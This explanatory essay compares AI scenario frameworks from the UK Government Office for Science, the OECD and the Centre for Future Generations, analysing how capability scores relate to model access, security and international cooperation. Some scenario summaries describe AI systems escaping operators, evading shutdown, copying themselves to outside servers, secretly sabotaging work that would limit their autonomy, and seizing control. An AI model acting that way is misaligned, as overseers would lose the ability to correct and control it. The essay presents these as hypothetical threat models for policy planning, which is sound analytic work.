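# How AI Capability Levels Shape Model Access, Security and International Cooperation in Scenarios

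## What scenario frameworks are and what they measure

A scenario framework is a method for describing several possible futures when nobody can say which will happen. Its builders pick a few important but uncertain factors, combine different outcomes of those factors, and write up the consistent combinations as contrasting stories. For example, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of 2030 for policymakers.

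Anyone who builds a set of scenarios has to decide which developments tend to occur together. If AI becomes very capable, they must decide whether more or fewer people get to use the best systems, whether safety methods keep up, and whether states agree on rules or race. Of the five British scenarios, the one with the most capable AI has few actors controlling the best systems, developers neglecting safety, and an arms race between the United States and China. Many other scenarios link the same factors. Whether these links hold depends on mechanisms and evidence, but also on exactly what "capable", "access" and "security" mean.

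### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives a probability for an event or a range for a number, so it can later be shown to be wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, predicted the length of software task that the best model would be able to complete about half the time by the end of the year. The median guess was a task that takes a human expert 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. By early March, METR had estimated a new model at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative with ten months of the year left.

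Forecasters can also revise their dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, publishes running estimates of when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Until recently, its most bullish member gave even odds of that happening before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 all of the forecasters thought it likely to happen in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress.

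The Government Office for Science assigns no such numbers to the British scenarios because it distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty. An insurer pricing fire cover faces risk and can estimate the likelihood of a fire from many past ones. Under deep uncertainty, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, and more data will not complete it. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which presents scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also assigns no probabilities. The specialists consulted for those scenarios faced similar uncertainty and had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of AI progress to 2030.

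Another reason not to give scenarios probabilities is that they are meant for testing plans, and an unlikely future may be the most useful one for that purpose. The British set leaves out any action by the UK government so that a department can add a policy to each of the five futures and look for where the policy fails. The five futures are also not mutually exclusive. The real 2030 may combine elements of several or move from one to another, so probabilities that add up to one would make little sense.

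A scenario is hard to refute, since it can be sound even if the future turns out differently. It can still be badly constructed if it combines things that have no good reason to go together, or leaves out a combination that could easily happen.

### The axes of the UK framework

*AI Scenarios 2030* is based on six "critical uncertainties", factors that are both highly influential and highly uncertain: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Each has a scale from 1 to 5. Adoption and labour displacement matter less here. The scales for the other four are described below.

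| Axis | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows. AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones, lacks full reliability and cannot learn continuously once in use. | Progress accelerates. AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities, learns from its mistakes and produces breakthrough insights. |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the frontier. Closed-weight models far outperform open ones. High costs and restricted releases limit the public's use of the best systems. | Many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Open and closed models are about equally capable. Everyone can get and afford the best systems. |
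| Security | AI often acts in unintended ways and evades human control, and nobody can fully explain its reasoning. Malfunctions and misuse are severe and widespread. | AI acts as intended and stays under human control, and people can understand its reasoning. Malfunctions and misuse are rarer and milder. |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry over powerful and militarised AI drives fragmentation and conflict. Supply chains suffer disruption. | Competition and militarisation persist, but states agree on shared governance standards. Supply chains are fairly stable. |

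The end points are only plausible extremes for 2030. A capability score of 1 still means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. Even at a cooperation score of 5, countries share only standards, and the arms competition continues.

The access row depends on the distinction between open-weight and closed-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A closed-weight model stays on computers that the developer controls, and customers use it through a service that the developer can price, monitor or switch off. According to the Government Office for Science, China has become the leader in open-weight systems since the Chinese firm DeepSeek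 released a cheaply trained model in January 2025.

That row also combines into one number how many developers are at the frontier, how far open models trail closed ones, what the best models cost, and whether developers release them at all. These factors can vary independently, so a world where one company sells its best model cheaply to everyone might score a 3, as might one where a dozen rivals each keep their best model in-house. The capability score covers only the most capable general-purpose systems (usually called frontier models), while the other scores include models behind the frontier. In a scenario with high capability and poor access, most people may therefore still have excellent AI, though not the best available.

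The framework's "security" axis covers whether AI does what its developers intend (alignment), whether people can correct or stop it (control), whether they can understand its reasoning (interpretability), and how much harm criminals and hostile states do with it (misuse). The 2023 version called this axis "safety", which fits its contents better. Many other authors use "security" more narrowly to mean protecting model weights against theft, which is more clearly called "weight security". A company could guard its weights perfectly and still have built a model that evades the company's control, and a thief can steal a well-behaved model and remove its safeguards.

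### How capable is "capable"?

The UK framework defines capability levels by comparing AI with people. In its lowest trajectory, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. Even so, by 2030 it writes nearly all code and beats experts in fields where a computer can check the answer. Skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation, open-ended work and sensitive judgement calls, and AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it. In the middle trajectory, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, beats them in certain domains, and can do most of what a remote worker does. In the highest, it outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

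The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes four classes of scenario, which the OECD's website offers as a baseline for analysing future developments. If progress *stalls*, systems in 2030 do tasks that take people hours, but they need a lot of human support and their reliability is patchy. If it *slows*, they handle well-scoped tasks that take people hours or days. If it *continues*, they can do many professional tasks in digital environments that might take a person a month, while people set the direction and limits. If it *accelerates*, they match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks and can revise their own strategic goals as circumstances change.

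The top three classes roughly match the three British trajectories, but the stall has no British counterpart. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, when a plateau at about that year's level still looked possible. By November 2026, the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. On that kind of work, AI has already passed the level it reaches by 2030 in the stall scenario.

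Each OECD class has a profile of nine abilities, including language, problem solving, social interaction and robotics. The paper also sketches variants in which some abilities lag, such as a "Forgetful AI" and a "Digital-Only AI". The profiles have an advantage over a single capability score because two systems with the same overall score could differ in the ability that matters for an argument, such as finding flaws in software or running a long research project unaided.

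### Level, speed and lag

The British framework sorts its three trajectories by speed (whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030) but describes them by level (what AI can do compared with people). All three run from 2026 to 2030, so faster average progress leads to a higher level. But the same high level could arrive in three years or in thirty, and AI can reach a high level even if progress slows. In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows after 2028, yet AI still writes nearly all code in 2030.

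The difference between the level of capability and the speed of progress matters because arguments about AI depend on one or the other. The damage a thief could do with stolen weights depends on the level, while whether a parliament can pass a law before the technology has changed depends on the speed. A claim that safety fails to keep up with "higher capability" may mean either, and evidence for one reading may be of little use in judging the other.

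The usual measure of speed is METR's "time horizon". METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this length is the time a human needs, not the time a model can work alone. A model's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

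The horizon has grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 196 days from 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports a current doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

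A doubling time turns a lag into a gap. Say that the leading model's task length doubles every *d* months, and that a follower, perhaps the best open-weight model, reaches each length *L* months after the leader. Since the leader stood where the follower stands now, it has gone through *L*/*d* doublings. Its tasks are therefore longer by a factor of

gap = 2^(*L*/*d*)

The same sum works for a safety test or a law that its authors designed around the models of *L* months ago.

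| Doubling time (*d*) | 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 5.9 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2 months | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |

A year behind used to mean a gap of about three; at the latest rate it means ten. Compare also the 18-month lag in the top row with the 6-month lag in the bottom one. The follower has cut its delay by two thirds, and the gap has grown from 5.9 to 8. So "open models are catching up" and "open models are falling further behind" can both be true at once, the first in months and the second in task length. To hold the gap at four times, a follower can afford to trail by 14 months when *d* is 7, but by only about seven when *d* is 3.6. (The formula assumes a steady *d*. If progress sped up during the lag, the exponent is the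 number of doublings that actually took place.)

The doubling time is fairly reliable, but the horizons are much less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people, however, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The lag formula uses only the doubling time, so most of this uncertainty doesn't affect it.

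It still depends on the choice of tasks. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained ones that a computer can mark, and progress on them may not carry over to work that calls for judgement. The November update added some work of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those seen at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google, and OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. If the internal data are the better guide to real work, *d* is longer for that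 work, and a follower one year behind trails by less than a factor of ten.

Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. On that view, "eight times" describes only task length. A lag in months does not require equal units, because an open model that can do today what the leading model could do a year ago is a year behind on any scale that ranks the models in the same order.

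## How scenario builders link capability to access, security and cooperation

Scenario builders usually add a link such as "more capable AI means fewer people with access to the best models" after they have set the scales, when they judge which scores fit together. The finished stories surround that judgement with so much detail that readers can easily mistake it for a finding.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

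The British scenarios of 2026 derive from an earlier set, which officials and more than 70 experts put together quickly in 2023, in time for that November's AI Safety Summit. The Government Office for Science published that set as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The method combined workshops with general morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many factors that are hard to measure. An analyst lists a few possible outcomes for each factor, forms every combination, and removes those that contradict themselves or make no sense. In 2023 this process took four steps.

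1. The team drew up 27 smaller uncertainties from workshops and desk research, and grouped them into five large ones: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics.
2. It gave each of the five an axis with two extreme outcomes for 2030. Capability, for instance, ran from gradual improvement under human oversight to an early general intelligence that sets its own goals and improves itself. Five axes with two ends each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
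3. It tested every outcome against every outcome on the other axes, and dropped the combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent. Thirteen survived.
4. Experts voted on the 13 to find a diverse and interesting five. The writers then put back the detail that the two-ended axes had removed, including scores from 1 to 5.

A few decisions in the third step can determine most of the result. Suppose the team had ruled that high capability and open access cannot coexist. The other three axes could still take either of their two values, so this ruling would have deleted 2³ = 8 combinations, a quarter of the total. Two such rulings would delete at most 16. The team deleted 19, so if it only ruled out pairs of outcomes, it must have ruled out at least three of the 40 possible pairs.

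Experts told the Government Office for Science which outcomes they thought most coherent with each other. For high capability, they named controlled access, less safety and low cooperation. This was a "best fit", which did not rule out AI that is both capable and open. One of the final five scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, scored 5 for both capability and access. In it, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents that need relatively little computing power, which the big laboratories do not anticipate.

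### The table in Annex B

For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science separated labour displacement from adoption, rewrote the evidence and wrote new stories. Annex B sets out how each uncertainty relates to the others. Its entry for higher capability covers the links to model access, security and international cooperation.

| Higher capability goes with | Reason given | What the reason depends on |
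|---|---|---|
| Lower distribution and model access | Leading technology companies would probably have driven the progress, using vast amounts of data and computing power, and so would control access. | The cost of building the best models |
| Lower security | Technical safety and governance tend to lag capability, and may lag further the faster it improves. | The speed of progress |
| Lower global cooperation | Higher capabilities increasingly drive arms-race dynamics, as they already do today. | What states think they could win or lose |

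The right-hand column is an interpretation, but it shows how much the phrase "higher capability" covers. The reason for lower access depends on how AI became capable. If someone reached the same level cheaply, as the open-source developers do in Unpredictable Advanced AI, that reason would no longer apply, but the other two would. If very capable AI arrived slowly, the reason for lower security would be weaker, but the AI could still frighten governments into a race.

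The annex pairs lower capability with higher access, because open-weight models may catch up when the leaders slow down, and a six-month lag matters less in a slow period. But according to the same entry, the gap between open and closed models has narrowed despite rapid progress, which is the opposite of what this pairing would lead one to expect.

For the security entry, experts in 2023 paired both ends of the capability axis with "less safe". They worried that misuse could still grow at the low end, especially if many weaker systems were in circulation and hard to regulate. The 2026 annex repeats this reasoning in nearly the same words but labels it "higher security". The new label implies that security falls as capability rises, whereas the 2023 labels did not distinguish the two ends by safety. But the reasoning is still a warning about misuse, so it supports the old label better.

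The wording on cooperation has also become stronger. In 2023 it was "plausible" that highly capable systems "could" drive an arms race, but in the 2026 capability entry they "increasingly drive" one. The cooperation entry in the same annex still says "could" and adds that powerful AI might also mobilise states to cooperate, which the capability entry leaves out.

The Government Office for Science pairs lower access with higher security, because closed models have more safeguards and anyone can strip the safeguards from an open one. Capability is also supposed to move in the opposite direction to both access and security. These three links can't all hold if each factor can only be high or low, because at least two factors must then share a setting. For example, high capability should mean low access and low security, but low access should mean high security.

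Every scenario at the extremes therefore has to break one of these links. A table of pairs does not show which one, so the writers have to judge which effect is stronger. In Take-Off, the scenario with the most capable AI, they break the link between access and security. Developers guard their weights and stop releasing open models, which should improve security, but the leading system has secretly acquired goals of its own and security has the worst rating on the scale.

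### The five British scenarios

These are the scores in the 2026 scenario texts for the four factors that matter here.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have equally capable AI, but progress slows for different reasons. In Slow Burn, developers run into limits on computing power, model design and specialised data. After a market correction in 2028, they focus on selling products. Price competition makes AI affordable, and open models narrow the gap. AI-assisted defenders generally keep pace with attackers.

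In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Businesses that cannot get enough computing power for the best proprietary models switch to cheaper open ones, the leading developers lose value, and American, European and Chinese providers compete on similar terms. Criminals and states use the same open models for cyberattacks that outpace defences, and occasionally a system escapes its operators, gathers resources and evades shutdown. In this scenario poor cooperation holds capability back, which reverses the causation in Annex B, where capability drives states apart.

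Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy make the best comparison, because the Government Office for Science describes their AI in almost identical words. Both follow the middle capability trajectory, in which AI completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. (Transformation Economy gets there from 2029, Augmented Growth by 2030.) Yet their cooperation scores are at opposite ends of the scale, and their access scores are two points apart. The writers separate them by changing other things:

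| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Several US companies | Two US companies, the only ones able to pay for the largest training runs |
| Open-weight models | Have partly closed the gap | Trail the frontier by around 18 months |
| Source of safety progress | Dangerous real-world incidents | Technical research |
| Misuse | Defensive AI stops most large-scale threats | Serious incidents persist, with help from open models |
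| Other states | Allies, including the EU, set shared safety standards, with only partial compliance internationally | Many depend on foreign AI, and their access partly follows their geopolitical alignment |

In Augmented Growth, accidents and misuse frighten governments into cooperating and developers into taking safety seriously, so a period of poor security leads to the highest security score in the set. These incidents explain much of the outcome, but they don't follow from the scenario's capability score. Transformation Economy could have included them instead, which would have made the two scenarios more similar.

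The cooperation score of 1 for Transformation Economy is also debatable. The low end of that scale is meant for rivalry over militarised AI that leads to conflict and disrupted supply chains. But under that heading the scenario mostly describes dependence, which may be bad for Britain in a different way. Countries outside the leading AI economies lose bargaining power and some freedom to set their own policies.

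Take-Off describes an arms race in which AI reaches the top of the capability scale by automating the research that improves it. The leading US companies have merged into a public-private partnership, and China has nationalised its AI sector. The US government gets the best systems first, its closest intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public is around six months behind the frontier. The leading system sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and its controllers dismiss the warning signs because they fear falling behind.

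Take-Off has the most capable AI in the set, and its best models are the most tightly held, but it still scores 2 for access, one point above Transformation Economy. This is because the access axis also counts price, and the AI available to the public in Take-Off remains relatively affordable.

Some of the scores are uncertain. The written descriptions of the charts put Slow Burn's security at around 5 instead of 4, and Augmented Growth's cooperation at around 4 instead of 5. Annex C, which compares the new scenarios with the old, gives Slow Burn an access score of 2, while the scenario text gives it 3.

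### What the scores can and cannot show

A correlation coefficient gives a compact measure of how far the writers made capability move with the other factors. It runs from −1 (one score always falls in step as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to +1 (they always rise in step). For two sets of scores *x* and *y*, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

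The correlation (r) between the capability and access scores for 2026 is about −0.64. Capability scores average 2.6 and access scores average 2.8. Multiplying each scenario's distance from the capability average by its distance from the access average gives −0.32, −3.52, +0.08, −0.72 and −1.92, in the order of the score table. These products add up to −6.4, and more than half of that total comes from Open Frontier. The squared distances add up to 11.2 for capability and 8.8 for access, and the square root of their product is about 9.93. Dividing −6.4 by 9.93 gives the correlation.

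The first two columns of figures below show the results of the same calculation for the other factors and for the scores that the Government Office for Science gave its 2023 scenarios. The last two columns leave out one scenario from the 2026 set.

| Capability with | 2023 | 2026 | 2026 without Take-Off | 2026 without Augmented Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | +0.22 | −0.64 | −0.71 | −0.66 |
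| Security | −0.24 | −0.33 | +0.69 | −0.52 |
| Cooperation | −0.79 | −0.29 | +0.17 | −0.82 |

All three links in Annex B appear in the 2026 column with the expected sign, but the security and cooperation links depend entirely on Take-Off. Without it, more capable AI goes with better security and slightly more cooperation. Replacing the disputed scores with the alternatives from the chart descriptions and Annex C changes the 2026 figures to −0.47, −0.43 and −0.41.

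The link between capability and access went from weakly positive in the 2023 edition to clearly negative in the 2026 edition because of two editorial decisions, not because of events in the world. In the 2023 set, two scenarios had an access score of 5, with capability scores of 5 and 3. In 2026, the Government Office for Science merged the more capable one, Unpredictable Advanced AI, into Take-Off, where access is poor. It renamed the other, AI "Wild West", Open Frontier and lowered its capability score from 3 to 1. The office itself says that AI advanced dramatically over those three years and that open models moved closer to the frontier.

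Cooperation moved the other way, from −0.79 to −0.29, because the office added the Augmented Growth scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Without that scenario, the figure would be −0.82, close to its 2023 value.

People chose the five scenarios for being plausible and different from one another, then assigned the scores by judgement. The correlation coefficients therefore describe what the authors assumed and selected, and are no evidence about whether capable AI will be closed, unsafe or divisive. Even if the scenarios had been drawn at random from all possible futures, a correlation across only five of them would have to be above about 0.88 or below about -0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

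Selecting scenarios can even create a link between capability and safety that nobody believes in. Suppose the two were unrelated, so that all four combinations of high and low were equally common. If an author who wants difficult futures drops the combination of high capability and high safety, the correlation across the remaining three is −0.5. The 2023 team left out largely benign scenarios because it wanted to challenge policymakers. It still kept two with capable and fairly safe AI, and made them difficult in other ways, such as job losses and a public backlash.

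### A larger grid with other exclusions

Like the British method, *The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, began with morphological analysis. But it divided the subject more finely, using nine yes-or-no questions about the world instead of scores on a few broad axes. The exact thresholds come from the methodology published alongside the scenarios, and the grouping in the left-hand column follows the British axes.

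| Subject | Parameter | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Economically useful agents | AI reliably plans and carries out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average paying jobs |
| Capability | Automated AI research | AI could speed up the whole research process at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses it that way |
| Access | Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
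| Access | Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Security | Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent misuse on a scale such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage |
| Security | Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
| Cooperation | Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
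| Cooperation | Escalating US-China rivalry | Both governments have launched projects, such as investments above $10 billion, to win a decisive advantage |
| Cooperation | Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, are bound by limits on developing the most powerful models |

Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The grid can distinguish a world with dangerous open models from one with misaligned closed models, whereas both might score 2 on the British security axis. The researchers started with 25 candidates and tried to keep the nine least dependent on one another. They left out protection against theft of model weights, treating it as an upstream cause that matters mainly because leaks create powerful open models and help China catch up.

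They then discarded combinations by looking at pairs and triplets of answers, and their reasons were of quite different sorts. Some came close to logic. An American developer cannot be a year ahead of all its competitors while the American lead over China is under a year, so they ruled out a clear front-runner together with a narrow US lead, unless a multilateral agreement coordinated development. (A Chinese developer a year ahead of everyone has no obvious place in this grid.)

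Other exclusions rested on a belief about how governments behave. The Centre for Future Generations discarded futures with an arms race but no automated AI research as unrealistic, because AI would probably not become such a national security priority without the exponential gains that automation brings. This exclusion builds a link between capability and rivalry into the grid. It rules out one combination of values for two of the nine parameters, which removes 2⁷ = 128 of the 512 futures.

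The researchers thought open models could plausibly become about as capable as closed ones without large-scale misuse. They still excluded that combination, because futures with misuse seemed more relevant to policymakers and they wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. (The code printed next to this exclusion denotes open models *with* failed guardrails, but the written explanation is clear.) This exclusion removes another 128 combinations. Together with the ruling on arms races, it removes 224, or 44% of the grid.

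The researchers sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups, then developed these into five scenarios with two endings each, using feedback from 20 outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry. The scenarios are organised by whether automated research makes progress fast or progress stays gradual, and by whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI.

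| Scenario | What happens | Two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls for lack of good data, and smaller, cheaper models spread widely. | Society adapts and AI becomes an ordinary tool; or hackers strip the safeguards from a capable open model and cyberattacks multiply. |
| Big AI | AI agents still need supervision, a few US companies dominate, and the US restricts open models. | Europe builds competitive open alternatives; or the companies use Europe's dependence on them against it. |
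| Diplomacy | Progress is fast until an AI agent copies itself to outside servers and steals about $140,000. Governments respond with joint safety research and limits on releases. | A treaty licenses advanced AI; or safety research stalls and rivalry returns. |
| Arms race | The US and China run secret state projects, and China steals American model weights. | War over Taiwan; or a tense truce among three blocs. |
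| Take-off | AI takes over its own development, and rival developers release ever stronger systems. | Abundance under largely benevolent AI; or AI systems seize control. |

The scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations include some combinations that the British set lacks. Its Take-off resembles the British Take-Off in capability and in the rivalry between the two powers, but access is more open. A Chinese company publishes the weights of two of its three superintelligent models because it fears that American firms will otherwise dominate. In the British scenario, rivalry gives developers a reason to restrict access to their models. Both responses to a race make sense, so high capability and low cooperation do not by themselves determine who gets the models.

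In Diplomacy, a capable system causes a scare that brings governments together, and their cooperation then reduces access. The US and China agree to keep their most capable models from the public and to ban open models above a certain size. In Annex B, by contrast, companies control access because they paid for the computing power.

Even within one scenario, the same level of capability can lead to different outcomes. Take-off, by the Centre for Future Generations, has two endings, and its yearly estimates of how far AI has automated AI research are identical for both from 2029. In one ending, people deliberate about what kind of future they want, while in the other, humanity is confined to part of the Earth. The outcome depends on whether the AI systems really had the goals they appeared to have.

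Some of the outside experts also questioned an assumption in the draft of Arms race, that competition between state-backed projects would end in acute conflict. They argued that the powers might instead settle into a long, wary standoff, so the researchers wrote that as an alternative ending.

### The combinations that are left out

A department that tests its plans against a set of scenarios can only find failures that occur in those scenarios. In the 2026 British set, the one scenario with a capability score above 3 has an access score of 2 and scores of 1 for both security and cooperation. Departments using this set therefore cannot test policies against AI that outperforms experts and is also widely available, or secure, or subject to common rules. A plan that works only because the best AI is scarce would pass the test at the set's highest capability level, but could fail in reality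 if such AI were widely available.

Users can narrow the range further without meaning to. The Government Office for Science describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning. The department assumed that advanced AI would arrive, which is reasonable for a long-term health strategy, so it picked Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, whose access scores are 3, 1 and 2. It left out Open Frontier, the only scenario in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, because the AI in that scenario was not capable enough. The department also extended the stories and reinterpreted access to mean the infrastructure and capability to deploy AI at scale. But anyone who makes the same selection from the original set will plan for capable AI without considering that the best of it might be open to all.

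The exclusions of the Centre for Future Generations leave different gaps. To keep its set of scenarios relevant and small, the Centre left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse, though it said it did not consider that combination unlikely. The finished stories do not follow this exclusion strictly. In one ending of Big AI, open European and community-built models give people a useful alternative to the American ones, and no large-scale misuse follows. But superintelligent open models appear only in Take-off, where terrorists use one to engineer and release a virus before the story divides into its two endings. Someone using the set to judge a ban on such models would therefore find no scenario in which they are released without large-scale misuse.

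There is also no scenario in which governments keep racing even though the breakthrough they expect never comes. In Arms Race, both governments start their projects in 2026, before AI agents have greatly accelerated research, but that acceleration begins in late 2027. In Plateau and Big AI, AI never takes over the research, and fears of an arms race fade.

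## Why the most capable models may reach fewer users

Annex B of the UK framework gives one reason to expect that more capable models will be less accessible, which is that the big technology companies that paid for the progress will control the results. Access can also be limited because a developer thinks a model is too dangerous to sell freely, a government wants it first or wants to keep it from foreigners, or there are too few chips to serve everyone.

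| Cause | What triggers it | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | The cost of a frontier model grows faster than most developers' budgets | Cheaper training methods, slower growth in spending, or shared funding |
| Danger | A model crosses a threshold for a harmful ability, such as breaking into well-protected computers | Safeguards that work, better defences, or rivals that release similar models anyway |
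| Strategic value | A government sees the model as a military or intelligence asset, or fears what foreigners could do with it | Legal limits, commercial pressure, or equally good foreign models |
| Scarce computing power | Demand exceeds the chips available to run the model, or the developer wants them for its own research | More chips, or models that need fewer |

Two of the causes, danger and strategic value, depend on what a model can do. The other two depend on the computing power needed to build or run it, which often rises with capability but doesn't have to.

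### Training costs and who can pay them

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost of frontier AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, citing 2024 work by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues that predates the latest models. At those rates, the leading model of 2030 would cost between 16 and 150 times as much as that of 2026. The developers of the most capable models are based in the United States and China, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power for building and running such systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its main model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI computation, in the company's largest training run "by far".

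Rising costs shut a developer out when they outgrow its budget. Say that its budget is *B* and a frontier training run costs *C*, and that each year the budget grows by a factor *b* and the cost by a larger factor *g*. The developer can keep up for

*n* = ln(*B*/*C*) / ln(*g*/*b*) years

A developer whose budget starts at ten times what it needs and grows by half each year can keep up for eight years if costs double annually, but for less than three if they grow 3.5-fold annually. If its budget starts at only twice what it needs, it can keep up for about two and a half years in the first case and ten months in the second. If costs grow no faster than budgets, no developer drops out, however capable the models become.

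Investors could also end the growth. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, most frontier developers have a debt-to-income ratio that few other industries would tolerate. If lenders lost patience, the weakest developers would probably fail first. That would leave fewer at the frontier, but the survivors would also slow down and become easier to catch up with.

These costs determine who can make the best models but don't directly determine who can use them, and they even give developers a reason to sell widely. A developer that spends $1 billion on training (a round number for illustration) must recover $1 million per customer if it has a thousand customers, but only $100 if it has ten million. Annex B's argument therefore explains why there would be few developers better than why there would be few users. For the best models to reach only a few people, something has to outweigh the developer's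 interest in having more customers.

### Danger

Danger can outweigh that interest. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling hazardous abilities, includes a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to cross it. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. If a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI must have stronger safeguards during development and before release, but the model could still reach the public.

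A developer can also withhold the dangerous abilities and release the rest. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted security partners could use it. Claude Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would get help only with those requests. As a result, the classifiers sometimes refuse legitimate requests from ordinary programmers.

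A model is hard to rate on an access scale from 1 to 5 when the public can use part of it but only a few organisations can use all of it.

Danger is also a weaker reason to restrict a model once competitors have similar ones. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 2 June, expected many other companies to match Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By the end of that month, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that a new OpenAI model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while using about a third as much output.

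The same danger gives developers a reason to widen access, because defenders need to find the flaws before attackers do. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. A programme for a few hundred organisations gives those running the most important systems time to fix flaws, but leaves most defenders without the tools.

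Woodward and Rogoyski are more suspicious of the argument. Developers must keep raising money to train new models, and announcements about how dangerous those models are can help attract attention. Outsiders should therefore be wary of accepting danger as the only reason for a small release, especially when the developer is also short of chips.

### Strategic value

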